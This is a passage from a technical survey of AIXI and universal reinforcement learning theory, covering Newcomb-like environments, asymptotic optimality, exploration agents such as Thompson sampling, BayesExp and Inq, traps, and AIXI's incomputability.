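Even an agent with a perfect memory may need to randomise if the environment responds to its policy. For example, a predictor might read the agent's policy before each step, find the most likely action, breaking ties alphabetically, and give a reward of 1 only if the agent does something else. A deterministic agent always takes its most likely action, so it gets 0. With two actions, an agent whose more likely action has probability $p$ gets an expected reward of $1-p$ per step, so the best policy is to toss a fair coin, which gets 1/2 on average.

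Here, the expected reward depends on when the agent tosses the coin. An agent that tosses once and then repeats the same action expects a reward of 1/2 at the first step and 0 afterwards, because its later actions are certain. In AIXI's setting, this policy would be equivalent to a lottery between "always 0" and "always 1". Here it earns more than the lottery, because both of those policies earn a reward of 0.

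An ordinary environment can contain a fixed prediction of one particular policy. For example, it might predict "always 0" and give a reward of 1 for any action other than 0. The deterministic policy "always 1" then gets the full reward. The predictor above is different because its prediction changes whenever the policy does. AIXI's environments receive only actions, so they cannot represent this dependence. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2022) studies environments that simulate the agent and respond to what it would do in hypothetical situations. Alexander's result on private notes does not cover these environments.

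Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study environments where rewards and transitions depend directly on the agent's action probabilities. In their example of self-driving cars, careful driving may look better than aggressive driving on any given day, but once other drivers know that these cars are always careful, they may cut in front of them more often. Always driving carefully therefore has a drawback that would not show up on a single careful day.

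The name comes from Newcomb's problem. In the version that *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box containing $1,000. The opaque box contains $1 million if a highly accurate predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

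Bell and colleagues use smaller numbers. The opaque box contains 10 with probability $p$, where $p$ is the probability that the agent's policy takes only that box, and the transparent box contains 5. For any fixed policy, taking both boxes pays 5 more than taking one. But the expected reward of the whole policy is

$$p \cdot 10p + (1-p)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p ,$$

which is highest at $p = 1$. The best policy is deterministic, but an agent that picks the better action given its current policy will not find it. The Bellman equation for the optimal value, which AIXI uses to choose actions, fails here.

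In another example, Death in Damascus, the optimal policy is random. Death predicts the agent's policy and goes to Damascus or Aleppo with the same probabilities as the agent. The agent receives a reward of 10 if it survives and 0 if it dies. If it stays in Damascus with probability $p$, its expected reward is $20p(1-p)$. This is 0 for either deterministic policy and has a maximum of 5 at $p = 1/2$.

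In Death in Damascus the two actions tie under the optimal policy, but another of Bell and colleagues' examples shows that randomness can do better even without a tie. If the policy takes action 1 with probability $p$, action 2 gives a reward of $-100(p - \frac{1}{2})^2$ and action 1 always gives 1 more. The optimal policy takes action 1 with probability 0.505, and its expected reward is about 0.5. Always taking action 1 gives −24. No tie-breaking rule could lead AIXI's method to the optimal policy, because action 1 is better than action 2 at every value of $p$.

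If rewards and transitions depend continuously on the policy, an optimal policy always exists, though it may be random. If they change abruptly, there may be no optimal policy. Suppose the reward equals the probability with which the agent takes action 1, but is zero if that probability is exactly 1. The agent can then improve on any probability below 1 by moving closer to 1, so no policy is optimal. Bell and colleagues expect continuity to be common in practice, because a predictor that estimates the agent's action probabilities by sampling its behaviour will react only slightly to small changes in them.

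Common learning algorithms estimate the value of each action in such environments and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues prove that if such an agent settles on a policy and its estimates are accurate, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that it takes only actions that are best given the policy itself. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is the only ratifiable policy, so a learner that settles gets a payoff of 5 instead of 10.

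In Death in Damascus, choosing by a fair coin is ratifiable, but some learners cannot converge to that policy. An $\varepsilon$-greedy agent almost always takes its preferred action and occasionally picks another at random, so it never gives the two actions equal probability. A softmax agent, whose probability of taking an action rises smoothly with the action's estimated value, can do better. In simulations of a version where dying in Aleppo is worth 5, softmax agents reliably learned the optimal policy of going to Aleppo with probability 2/3, if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. Bell and colleagues also construct a three-action problem in which even softmax agents almost surely never converge to a policy.

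How much this supports randomness depends on what the predictor can know. If it can foresee the result of each coin toss, a random agent earns no more from the first predictor than a deterministic one. Bell and colleagues note that in most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor guesses the action itself with a fixed accuracy and the agent cannot randomise unpredictably. Those versions fit the ordinary setting. With 90 per cent accuracy and the payments above, taking one box is worth 9 and taking both is worth 6, so an agent that knows this takes one box. Bell and colleagues consider their own version more realistic for AI systems, since others may know a program's source code, and therefore its probabilities, without knowing its random numbers.

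### Translations between deterministic and random settings

AIXI's setting always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, but random agents may still matter to the theory. In *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander and Pedersen (2025) compare four frameworks, which differ in whether they allow random agents and whether they allow random environments. They ask whether agents from one framework can be converted to another while keeping their relative performance.

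A translation converts every agent $\pi$ of the first framework into an agent $\pi^*$ of the second. It also converts every environment $\mu$ of the second framework into an environment $\mu_*$ of the first, so that the original agents can be compared there. It must satisfy

$$V^{\pi^*}_{\mu} < V^{\rho^*}_{\mu} \quad \text{exactly when} \quad V^{\pi}_{\mu_*} < V^{\rho}_{\mu_*}$$

for all agents $\pi$ and $\rho$ and every environment $\mu$. Two further conditions exclude trivial cases, such as making all agents perform equally. Of the twelve possible translations, five exist.

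| From | To |
|---|---|
| Deterministic agents, random environments | Each of the other three |
| Deterministic agents, deterministic environments | Random agents, deterministic environments |
| Random agents, random environments | Random agents, deterministic environments |
| Random agents, deterministic environments | None |

The five translations between the four frameworks treat a deterministic agent or environment as a special case of a random one. No two of the frameworks translate both ways, so no two are equivalent in this sense.

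Alexander and Pedersen rule out the other seven by mixing agents. Suppose a translation existed from the framework where everything may be random to the one where everything is deterministic. Two random agents, one better than the other in some environment, can be mixed with a weight of 1/3, 2/5, 3/7 and so on for the better one. These weights keep rising but stay below 1/2, so the mixtures form an endless series of improving agents, all worse than a mixture that gives the better agent a weight of 3/4. The translation would have to preserve this order in a single deterministic environment. But if rewards are whole numbers, a deterministic agent's total reward there is also a whole number, and an endless series of increasing whole numbers cannot stay below another whole number.

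Alexander and Pedersen do not know whether the result holds when rewards can be fractions. Their argument does not carry over to AIXI's usual setting, where the total is a discounted sum. With rewards of 0 and 1 and discount weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, even a deterministic agent in a deterministic environment can get any total between 0 and 1, so an endless series of improvements is possible.

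The theorem is also about ranking all agents, including mediocre ones, while AIXI's definition requires only a best one, so the theorem does not conflict with the existence of a deterministic optimal policy. It is relevant to measures of intelligence, where allowing random agents may change which comparisons are possible. Even there the connection to AIXI is indirect, because Alexander and Pedersen could not prove that translations preserve the Legg-Hutter measure, which AIXI maximises. They instead used a method in which environments vote on which of two agents is better.

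## Exploration: why AIXI can fail to learn the best policy

Because AIXI gets evidence only about the actions it takes, it may settle permanently on a policy much worse than the best one. This can happen under any prior, not only a dogmatic one. Some modified agents learn to act optimally in every computable environment, but they have to keep trying actions that could be disastrous.

### When a Bayes-optimal agent stops exploring

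Suppose that action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. With probability $p$, action 1 always gives a reward of 1, and otherwise it always gives 0. The agent can find out which by trying action 1 once. The discount factor is 0.9.

An agent that never tries action 1 has a value of 0.5. If it tries action 1 now, it gets a value of 1 with probability $p$. Otherwise it gets one reward of 0 and then 0.5 forever, which has a value of $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$. Trying is therefore worthwhile only if

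$$p + 0.45\,(1-p) > 0.5, \quad \text{that is, if } p > \tfrac{1}{11} .$$

At $p = 0.05$, trying action 1 has a value of 0.4775, so the agent takes action 0. The reward of 0.5 provides no evidence about action 1, so $p$ stays at 0.05 and the agent never tries it.

With a discount factor of $\gamma$, the threshold is $(1-\gamma)/(2-\gamma)$. A more patient agent accepts worse odds, with a threshold of 1/101 at $\gamma = 0.99$, but the threshold stays above 0 for every fixed discount factor below 1. If the bad outcome is a trap, in which every later reward is 0, the threshold is 1/2 for every discount factor, as in the earlier example of environments G and H.

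An agent may also explore for a while and then stop. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give an example in which action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5, while action 1 gives 0 before some unknown step $i$ and 1 from then on. The prior assigns probability 1/2 to the hypothesis that action 1 always gives 0, and $\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$ to each starting step $i = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$ At step 0, the probability that action 1 already gives 1 is 1/4, and trying it has a value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for action 0. If the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that action 1 will ever give 1 is now 1/103. This is below 1/11, the threshold for trying action 1, so the agent never tries it again, even if the reward would change to 1 at step 200. In general, the probability after a failure at step $n$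 is $1/(n+3)$, so any failure from step 9 onwards ends exploration.

The agent is right to stop exploring, given its own beliefs, because Bayes-optimality concerns only average performance over environments. It can still fail to be asymptotically optimal, which requires eventual success in each environment.

### Three versions of asymptotic optimality

Let $D_t = V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})$ be the gap between the best achievable value and the agent's value at step $t$. A policy $\pi$ is asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if this gap converges to zero in every environment $\mu$ of the class. Versions of asymptotic optimality differ in the kind of convergence they require.

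| Version | Condition |
|---|---|
| Strong | $D_t \to 0$ with probability 1 |
| In mean | the expected value of $D_t$ tends to 0 |
| Weak | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^n D_t \to 0$ with probability 1 |

Strong optimality implies both optimality in mean and weak optimality. An agent that is optimal in mean may make serious mistakes forever, as long as their probability tends to 0, and a weakly optimal agent may do so as long as the fraction of time it spends on them tends to 0.

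Neither of these weaker conditions implies the other. An agent that always chooses the better of two actions except at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on makes only 20 mistakes in the first million steps, so it is weakly optimal. It is not optimal in mean, because the gap at those steps never shrinks. Another agent might divide its life into blocks, each twice as long as the last, and independently waste the whole of block $k$ with probability $1/k$. The chance of waste tends to 0, so this agent is optimal in mean. But because $1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \cdots$ has no finite sum, it wastes infinitely many blocks with probability 1. At the end of each wasted block it has wasted at least half its life so far, so it is not weakly optimal.

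All three versions measure the gap from the situation the agent is in. Once the agent has fallen into a trap, even the best policy earns nothing from there, so the gap is 0. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, note that an agent that destroys itself at the first step and receives 0 forever satisfies the definition.

### Orseau's result

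Hutter once conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 and returned to the result in a 2013 journal paper, *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions*. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) identifies the key step of the 2010 proof as showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring in some environments.

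Roughly, the argument uses two environments. In $\mu$, action 0 gives a reward of 0.5 and action 1 gives 0, so the agent loses reward whenever it tries action 1 and finds nothing useful. If it kept trying action 1, it would learn to predict the results accurately and no longer expect the action to be worth trying. So from some step $T$ onwards, the agent takes only action 0. The other environment, $\nu$, is the same as $\mu$ until step $T$, after which action 1 gives a reward of 1. It is computable because its program only needs the program for $\mu$ and the number $T$.

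AIXI receives the same percepts in $\nu$ as in $\mu$, so it takes the same actions. In $\nu$ it therefore loses 0.5 at every step after $T$. Its average loss tends to 0.5, so AIXI is not even weakly optimal.

Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, which requires a specially built reference machine, makes AIXI follow one chosen bad policy. Orseau's result applies to every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior over this class. Changing the reference machine changes which environments AIXI fails in, but AIXI always fails in some.

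### Which agents can be asymptotically optimal

Lattimore and Hutter found that, for the class of all deterministic computable environments, whether any other agent could do better than AIXI depends on the discount function.

They first prove that no policy is strongly optimal in this class if the discount function is computable. Suppose action 0 gives a reward of 0.5 and action 1 gives 0, and consider blocks of consecutive steps long enough to contain a quarter of the remaining discount weight. With a discount factor of 0.9, three steps are enough. Taking action 1 for a whole block lowers the agent's value by a fixed amount, so a strongly optimal policy can do this only finitely often, and never after some step $T$. Now change the environment so that, once the agent has taken action 1 for a whole block after $T$, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. The agent never completes such a block,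 so its value stays at 0.5 or less, while the best policy has a value of at least 0.75.

Lattimore and Hutter's proof that no agent can satisfy the strong version covers only deterministic policies, because they define a policy as a function from histories to actions. The paper's abstract omits this restriction and says "no agent". A random agent may stop exploring at a different step in each run, or never, in which case no single $T$ works for all runs.

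A random agent also loses less value by exploring, because its value is an expectation over its own future random choices. If it explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, it explores infinitely often, but the expected loss at any late step is tiny. Whether some random policy could be strongly optimal remained open until 2019.

Under some discount functions, no deterministic policy can be weakly optimal. With weights $\gamma_k = \frac{1}{k(k+1)}$, for example, half of the remaining weight at step $t$ lies in the next $t$ steps, so the agent looks further ahead in proportion to $t$. An environment can then require the agent to explore from some step $t$ until step $2t$ to reach a large reward. If the agent keeps exploring this way, each exploration has taken up half of all its steps so far by the time it ends, but if it stops, it may never find the reward.

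Under geometric discounting, $\gamma_k = \gamma^k$, an agent always looks equally far ahead. Lattimore and Hutter construct a weakly optimal agent for this case. It keeps a list of all deterministic computable environments and acts optimally for the first one that fits its history. At each step $k$, it also starts a burst of random actions with probability $1/k$, and each burst lasts $\log k$ steps. It starts about 14 bursts in its first million steps.

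Suppose the first environment on the list keeps leading the agent to a bad policy. Eventually, a burst of exploration begins at such a time and happens to follow the best policy for long enough to refute that environment. The agent then moves down the list. It never moves past the true environment, so it changes its model only finitely many times. A fixed but incomputable random sequence can replace the coin tosses, which makes the policy deterministic.

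No computable deterministic policy is even weakly optimal, because an environment can run the policy's program to predict its next action and give a reward of 1 only for a different action. Cohen and colleagues (2019) add that a simple modification of this argument shows that no computable random policy is strongly optimal.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, chooses actions by drawing a hypothesis at random and acting as if it were true. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) adapted it to AIXI's setting.

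1. Draw an environment $\rho$ at random, with probability equal to its current posterior weight.
2. Find the effective horizon, which is the number of steps that carry all but a share $\varepsilon_t$ of the remaining discount weight. The numbers $\varepsilon_t$ shrink to 0 over time.
3. Follow the best policy for $\rho$ for that many steps, then draw again from the updated posterior.

With a discount factor of 0.9 and $\varepsilon_t = 0.05$, the effective horizon is 29 steps.

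In the earlier example with $p = 0.05$, AIXI never tries action 1. Thompson sampling draws a hypothesis every 29 steps, and each draw has a 0.05 probability of selecting the hypothesis that action 1 pays. This takes 20 draws on average, so the first try comes after about 550 steps on average. The chance of no try in 100 draws is about 0.6 per cent. If action 1 does pay, the first reward raises $p$ to 1 and the agent takes action 1 from then on. If it does not, the agent may waste the rest of that 29-step period before returning to action 0 for good.

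Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean in any countable class that contains the true environment $\mu$, including random environments. The posterior weight of $\mu$ does not tend to 0, so the agent keeps drawing $\mu$ and following its best policy, $\pi^*_\mu$. It also keeps drawing any other environment $\rho$ whose weight persists, and following $\pi^*_\rho$. Its forecasts must then become accurate for both policies, so $\rho$ and $\mu$ come to agree about the value of each:

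$$V^*_\mu = V^{\pi^*_\mu}_\mu \approx V^{\pi^*_\mu}_\rho \leq V^{\pi^*_\rho}_\rho \approx V^{\pi^*_\rho}_\mu .$$

The inequality holds because $\pi^*_\rho$ is the best policy in $\rho$. The agent's policy after drawing $\rho$ is therefore nearly optimal in $\mu$ too, although the agent may never learn which of the two environments it is in. Unlike Lattimore and Hutter's weakly optimal agent, Thompson sampling needs no limit on how fast the effective horizon grows.

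The agent is not strongly optimal, because it commits to each draw. Suppose a better reward might lie behind two consecutive exploratory actions, each of which gives a reward of 0, but nothing is actually there. After the first action, it is best to turn back, which has a value of 0.45 at a discount factor of 0.9. Thompson sampling takes the second action instead, which lowers its value to at most 0.405. With probability 1 this happens infinitely often, so the gap between its value and the optimal value does not converge to 0. Leike and colleagues leave open whether the agent is weakly optimal. Later papers, including *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017), describe it as weakly optimal, but the 2016 proof does not establish this.

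Thompson sampling can also lose a lot of reward while it explores. Leike and colleagues consider a choice among $n+1$ actions, where the first gives a reward of $1 - \varepsilon$, one unknown action gives 1 and the rest give 0. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the Bayes-optimal agent always takes the first action. Thompson sampling tries about half of the others before it finds the best one. With $n = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the Bayes-optimal agent loses 10 units of reward over 1,000 steps, and Thompson sampling loses about 500.

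In AIXI's own class, a suitable prior can make this loss very small at the start. The class contains the universal mixture $\xi$, and the prior can give it a weight close to 1. The agent then draws $\xi$ most of the time and acts like AIXI, so its initial value under the mixture can be as close to AIXI's as desired. It remains optimal in mean because it still draws every other environment with some probability.

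### Exploring to gain information

Thompson sampling tests only policies that would be best in some environment it still considers possible. BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore developed in 2013, instead explores whenever it expects to learn enough. It measures learning by how far its beliefs move. If a new stretch of history $h'$ changes the weights from $w(\nu \mid h)$ to $w(\nu \mid hh')$, the information gain is

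$$\sum_\nu w(\nu \mid hh') \log \frac{w(\nu \mid hh')}{w(\nu \mid h)} .$$

BayesExp normally acts like AIXI. When the expected information gain from the most informative policy exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon_t$, it follows that policy for one effective horizon, as a knowledge-seeking agent would. The threshold falls to 0 over time. In the example with $p = 0.05$, a single try of action 1 removes the uncertainty and has an expected information gain of about 0.29 bits, so BayesExp tries action 1 when the threshold drops below that value.

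If the prior has finite entropy, the agent can gain only a finite amount of information, so its bursts of exploration become rarer. Between bursts, its forecasts are nearly right for all courses of action, including those it does not take. Leike proves that BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal. The result requires the effective horizon to grow more slowly than time, since otherwise single bursts could take up a fixed share of the agent's lifetime.

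BayesExp has the same weakness as Thompson sampling in the two-step example, because it commits itself to a whole burst. Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, avoids such commitments. In their 2019 paper, Cohen and colleagues define an $m$-step expedition as the plan for $m$ steps with the highest expected information gain. At each step Inq either acts like AIXI or takes the next action of some expedition. It may choose one that starts now or one that would have started $k$ steps ago. For each $m$ and $k$, the probability of taking that expedition's next action is

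$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\; \eta \cdot G_{m,k}\right\} ,$$

where $G_{m,k}$ is the gain that the agent expected at the expedition's starting point and $\eta$ is a constant. The first term ensures that the probabilities never add up to more than 1. In the example with $p = 0.05$ and $\eta = 1$, and with information in bits, one-step expeditions alone give Inq a 29 per cent chance of trying action 1 at the first step.

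Inq draws again at every step, so completing an $m$-step expedition takes $m$ separate decisions to continue. If the expected gain from $m$-step expeditions exceeded some fixed level infinitely often, each decision to continue would have at least some fixed probability $\delta$, and the agent would complete the expedition with probability at least $\delta^m$ on each occasion. It would then gain an infinite amount of information, which is impossible when the prior has finite entropy. So the expected gain and the probability of exploring both tend to 0. By then the agent's forecasts are accurate for every course of action over any fixed number of steps.

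Cohen and colleagues prove that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including random ones, provided that the effective horizon stays bounded, as it does under geometric discounting. The 2011 proof had left this question open. The agent also needs a prior with finite entropy, so they use weights proportional to $2^{-(1+\varepsilon)K(\nu)}$ instead of $2^{-K(\nu)}$. They suspect, but do not prove, that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in this class of environments.

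### Optimism and random actions

An agent can also explore without acting randomly. In 2015, Peter Sunehag and Hutter studied optimistic agents, which act as if they were in the environment that offers the most reward among those their evidence has not ruled out. In the example, an optimistic agent tries action 1 at the first step however small $p$ is, because one of the two environments offers a reward of 1 forever.

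In a finite class of deterministic environments, each failed prediction rules out at least one environment, so the optimistic agent's predictions can fail only finitely often. After the last failure, the agent gets exactly the reward its chosen environment predicts. That is at least as much as the best policy could get in the true environment, since the true environment was also a candidate. The agent is therefore strongly optimal in such a class, even though it is deterministic. This is consistent with Lattimore and Hutter's result, which concerns an infinite class. For every number $n$, their class contains an environment in which the $n$th try of action 1 brings maximal reward forever, so a naive optimistic agent would keep trying that action indefinitely. In 2020, Cohen and colleagues described optimism as weakly optimal in a restricted set of environments.

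An $\varepsilon$-greedy agent that takes a random action with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ may miss opportunities that become rare fast enough. Suppose that action 1 can reveal something only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The probabilities of exploring at those steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which sum to 1, so the agent tries action 1 there only finitely often. A constant exploration rate solves this problem but makes the agent lose some reward forever.

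*A Model-Free Universal AI* adds exploration at a constant rate to Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that predicts the values of its own actions. The agent's value then comes within a margin of the optimum, and the margin depends on the exploration rate. An earlier proof that Self-AIXI is asymptotically optimal without added exploration relied on unjustified assumptions.

### Gridworld experiments

The theorems give no rates of convergence, so an agent with a better guarantee may do worse for a very long time. Aslanides and colleagues ran the first experimental comparison of these agents in 2017, using simplified versions in small mazes.

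Most of the runs used a grid of 10 by 10 tiles. The agent could move in four directions or stand still, and it could see only which of the four neighbouring tiles were walls. Walking onto an empty tile gave a reward of −1, and bumping into a wall gave −10. One tile held a dispenser that gave a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 at each step, but it looked like an empty tile. The agents used a discount factor of 0.99, planned six steps ahead and evaluated plans with 600 random simulations per step. Aslanides and colleagues averaged the results over 50 runs.

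Each agent had one of two kinds of model. With the first, simpler kind, the agent knew the maze and was uncertain only about the dispenser's position, which left 100 hypotheses. With the second, it was also uncertain about the walls, the number of dispensers and how often they gave reward. The approximation of AIXI explored more of the maze and received more reward with the second model, because it had more to learn. With both models it effectively stopped exploring after about 150 steps. In one 20 by 20 maze it settled at a poor dispenser and never found a better one.

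Thompson sampling nevertheless did worse than the approximation of AIXI, with a low average reward and large differences between runs. Each draw from the simpler model placed the dispenser on one tile, so the agent went there and waited for the rest of the period. If the tile was more than six steps away, the reward was beyond the planning horizon and the agent did nothing useful. The gap narrowed when both agents planned ten steps ahead and had 100 milliseconds per action, because Thompson sampling plans with only one environment at a time and so can run more simulations.

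These results do not conflict with the theorems. At a discount factor of 0.99, the first 300 or so steps carry 95 per cent of the weight, so a six-step planner differs greatly from the agents that the theorems describe. With only 100 possible positions for the dispenser, searching the maze is also worthwhile for the approximation of AIXI, and the lack of a long-run guarantee matters little.

Cohen and colleagues added Inq to the comparison in 2019, with the same discount factor, planning depth and number of simulations. None of these mazes contained a trap. Inq performed about as well as BayesExp and Thompson sampling on the 10 by 10 grids. On the 20 by 20 grids, it matched BayesExp and outperformed Thompson sampling, which more often sampled dispenser locations beyond its planning range.

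### Why asymptotically optimal agents fall into traps

If the bad outcome in the example with $p = 0.05$ is a trap, Thompson sampling still has a 5 per cent chance of selecting the good hypothesis at each draw, so it eventually tries action 1 with probability 1. Under the prior, it therefore has a 95 per cent chance of getting stuck with a reward of 0 forever, while AIXI continues to receive 0.5.

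Cohen and colleagues (2020) show that every asymptotically optimal agent has this problem. They assume that the true environment offers no "heaven", meaning that the agent's value does not approach the maximum of 1. Suppose that a strongly optimal agent carries out some computable plan of finite length only 50 times, although the opportunity keeps returning. There is a computable environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the agent carries out the plan for the 51st time, and then gives maximal reward forever. The agent would never receive that reward, which contradicts its optimality. It must therefore carry out every such plan infinitely often.

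If a plan has at least a 0.1 per cent chance of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving 10,000 attempts is at most 0.005 per cent, and the chance of surviving endless attempts is 0. The more general theorem is that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. The agent is therefore eventually either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it can no longer reach any situation in which it could destroy itself. A similar theorem holds for weakly optimal agents, if "inaccessible" also covers opportunities that become too rare. Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq explore in this way even in environments that violate the no-heaven assumption.

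The word "incapacitated" fits some agents better than others. A chess program, for example, doesn't need the ability to destroy itself. But Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced agent in the real world, like a person, would lose many ordinary abilities if it lost all access to danger, since even a pen can be dangerous.

They conclude that AIXI's decision to stop exploring "seems like reasonable behavior". That defence depends on the prior, because avoiding an action is prudent when the agent has evidence of danger, but a dogmatic prior makes the agent avoid it without any evidence.

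### Regret when mistakes are recoverable

A stricter standard than asymptotic optimality is regret, the difference between the total reward that the best policy would have collected over $m$ steps and the total that the agent expects to collect:

$$R_m(\pi, \mu) = \sup_{\pi'} \mathbb{E}^{\pi'}_\mu\Big[\sum_{t=1}^m r_t\Big] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_\mu\Big[\sum_{t=1}^m r_t\Big] .$$

Regret is the reward an agent loses by not following the best policy from the start, so an agent that falls into a trap adds to its regret at every later step. If a class of environments contains traps, no agent can keep its regret low in all of them. The same action may be necessary in one environment and lead into a trap in another, and the agent cannot tell which environment it is in without trying the action.

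Leike and colleagues therefore assume recoverability. An environment is recoverable if an agent that follows any policy, however bad, for the first $t-1$ steps and then switches to the optimal one can still obtain nearly the same value as if it had acted optimally throughout, with the difference tending to 0 as $t$ grows. They also assume that the discount weights are positive and never increase, and that the effective horizon grows more slowly than time. Under these assumptions, every policy that is asymptotically optimal in mean, including Thompson sampling, has sublinear regret, meaning that its average regret per step, $R_m/m$, tends to 0.

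Recoverability is a strong assumption under geometric discounting. Suppose the agent can always recover from a mistake, but doing so takes 20 steps. At a discount factor of 0.9, those steps carry 88 per cent of the remaining weight at every point in the agent's life, so the loss in value does not tend to 0. A growing horizon removes this difficulty. With weights $\gamma_t = e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$, 95 per cent of the remaining weight falls on the next 600 or so steps at step 10,000 and on the next 6,000 or so at step one million, so a 20-step detour matters less and less. But Inq's guarantee of strong optimality requires a bounded horizon, so it does not cover an agent with these weights.

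### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose a weaker guarantee for environments with real traps. Their agent, Mentee, explores only by letting a mentor, who may be human, choose its actions. It is more likely to defer to the mentor when it expects to learn more about the environment or the mentor's policy. Otherwise it maximises expected reward, like AIXI. With a bounded horizon, the probability of deferring tends to 0, and Mentee's value eventually matches or exceeds that of the mentor's policy.

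Mentee was tested in a 10 by 10 maze in which each tile had a 20 per cent chance of being a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than Thompson sampling, BayesExp, Inq and the mentor itself. The other learning agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor in about 7 per cent of steps.

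The guarantee covers only Mentee's exploration. When Mentee is maximising reward, it can still enter a trap if its model wrongly predicts that an action the mentor never took is safe.

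## Environments outside the computable class, including other agents

No exploration rule helps an agent whose class of environments leaves out the true one. AIXI's convergence results assume realizability, meaning that the true environment belongs to the class and has positive prior weight. AIXI's class contains every computable environment, so Leike and Hutter call this assumption "rather weak". But it can fail when the environment contains a second AIXI, because AIXI is not computable.

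Without realizability, more data can make an agent more confident in a false hypothesis. For example, an agent can take a safe action that always gives a reward of 0.55, or a risky action that gives 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The agent's class contains only two hypotheses about the risky action, success rates of 0.3 and 0.6, and the agent starts with 90 per cent of its belief on 0.6. After 200 tries with 100 successes, the odds in favour of 0.6 have grown by a factor of about 600,000. The agent is now almost certain that the rate is 0.6, so it keeps taking the risky action and loses an average of 0.05 in reward per step compared with the safe action.

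### Why AIXI is outside its own class

Suppose some program computed AIXI's actions. Leike and Hutter define a computable environment $\mu$ that runs this program, gives reward 0 as long as the agent's actions match the program's output, and gives reward 1 forever after the first deviation. AIXI never deviates from its own policy, so it always receives 0. By on-policy convergence, its estimate of future reward falls towards 0.

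The universal mixture gives $\mu$ some prior weight, say 0.001. That weight never falls, because $\mu$ predicts every percept correctly. Deviating has a value of 1 in $\mu$ and therefore at least 0.001 in the mixture. Once AIXI's estimate for its own policy drops below 0.001, deviating has a higher value, which contradicts the assumption that the policy is optimal. So no program computes AIXI, regardless of the reference machine.

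An environment can pass the first agent's actions to a second AIXI as percepts and report the second agent's actions back. It gives probability 1 to a single report each time. A lower semicomputable environment with proper probabilities is always computable, so if this environment were in the class, a program could use it to compute AIXI's actions. No program can do that, so the environment is outside the class. The first agent might still predict the second one well, for example if the second took the same action forever, but the convergence theorem does not guarantee it.

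### How incomputable AIXI is

The arithmetical hierarchy ranks problems by difficulty, including incomputable ones, according to how many nested searches they involve. Questions that a program can answer are at the bottom. The halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops, is one level up. A single search through the program's steps can confirm that it stops, but not that it runs forever. The question of whether a program prints infinitely many symbols is higher still. For every number $n$, there must be a time by which the program has printed $n$ symbols, so the question involves an endless list of searches.

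The halting problem is limit computable. A program can guess that another program never halts, then change its answer if it sees that program stop. Its final answer is always correct, although we may never know that it is final. No program can do this for the question about infinitely many symbols. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should be at least limit computable, because an ordinary computer cannot approximate anything higher in the hierarchy.

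Their upper bounds for AIXI with discounted rewards depend on which value function it uses.

| Value function | Exact AIXI | Within a fixed $\varepsilon$ of the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Hutter's original formula | at most two levels above limit computable | at most one level above |
| Recursive value | at most one level above | limit computable |

The original formula counts only rewards in histories that never end, so evaluating it involves finding out whether an environment goes on forever. The recursive value avoids this problem. Accepting a small loss $\varepsilon$ removes another level of incomputability, because the agent no longer has to recognise exact ties between actions. The loss can shrink to 0 over time at any computable rate.

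Leike and Hutter show that AIXI can be at least as hard to compute as the halting problem by building a reference machine that gives a large weight to a particular environment. In this environment, a signal specifies a program, and the agent then chooses between two actions. The first gives a reward of 1/2. The second gives a reward of 1 if the program halts, and otherwise the environment returns nothing more. Any nearly optimal agent must choose the second action exactly when the program halts, so its choices solve the halting problem. For such machines, even a nearly optimal approximation of AIXI is incomputable and therefore still falls outside the class of computable environments that AIXI considers.

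The paper's abstract says that AIXI is not limit computable, but the proof covers only the original formula with suitably chosen reference machines. For the recursive value, the lower bound for exact AIXI is the halting problem, which is limit computable, so the paper leaves open whether exact recursive AIXI is ever limit computable. The only lower bound that holds for every reference machine is that AIXI is not computable.

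### The grain-of-truth problem

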